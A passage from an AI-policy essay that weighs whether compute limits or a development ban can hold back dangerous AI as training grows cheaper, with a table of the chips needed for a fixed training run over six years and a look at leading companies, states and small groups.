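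Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that a ban may be less necessary than the draft assumes, because limits on compute could also slow efficiency gains. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that hardware limits can't stop all such gains, and recommends that governments monitor algorithmic research and possibly guide it. IFP's proposal to set thresholds for particular kinds of automated research would also be narrower than a ban.

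The case for a ban also depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Over two years, gains of three- to fourfold a year come to between 9- and 16-fold, and regulators could offset much of that by lowering their limits. Over 20 years, threefold annual gains would multiply to about 3.5 billion-fold, which no compute limit could offset. Barnett thinks some restrictions would be necessary to restrain progress for more than a few months. But a slowdown meant to gain a year or two could still work if more training escaped the limits than a decades-long halt would allow.

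### Leaders, states and small groups

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and a developer wants to train for it in 90 days at the speed of V3's chips:

| Time from now | Chips needed at 3× a year | Chips needed at 4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 38,000 | 38,000 |
| 2 years | 4,200 | 2,400 |
| 4 years | 470 | 150 |
| 6 years | 52 | 9 |

Cheap training weakens enforcement least against the leading companies. A company that wants the most capable model will spend its savings on a stronger one, so it will still need huge data centres that a regulator can find. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require American companies to pace development today with almost no preparation. The main obstacles are political and legal. For example, competitors that agree on a pace may break antitrust law, so Amodei wants the government to mediate such talks or narrowly permit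 them.

A state that wanted to overtake the frontier in secret would also need a great many chips. If it only wanted a particular capability, it would have to hide 38,000 chips today but perhaps only 4,200 in two years. Cheap training makes such a project harder to detect, though a government that refuses inspection can be a problem whatever training costs. An agreement would therefore need a way to lower its limits as training becomes more efficient.

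Small groups benefit most from falling costs. In this example, the training would fit within the MIRI draft's 16-chip allowance after about seven years at the slower rate, or five and a half at the faster one. Small groups won't have to wait that long if someone publishes a dangerous model's weights. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a single cluster of a few chips, so once the weights are public, even a perfectly enforced limit on training would come too late.
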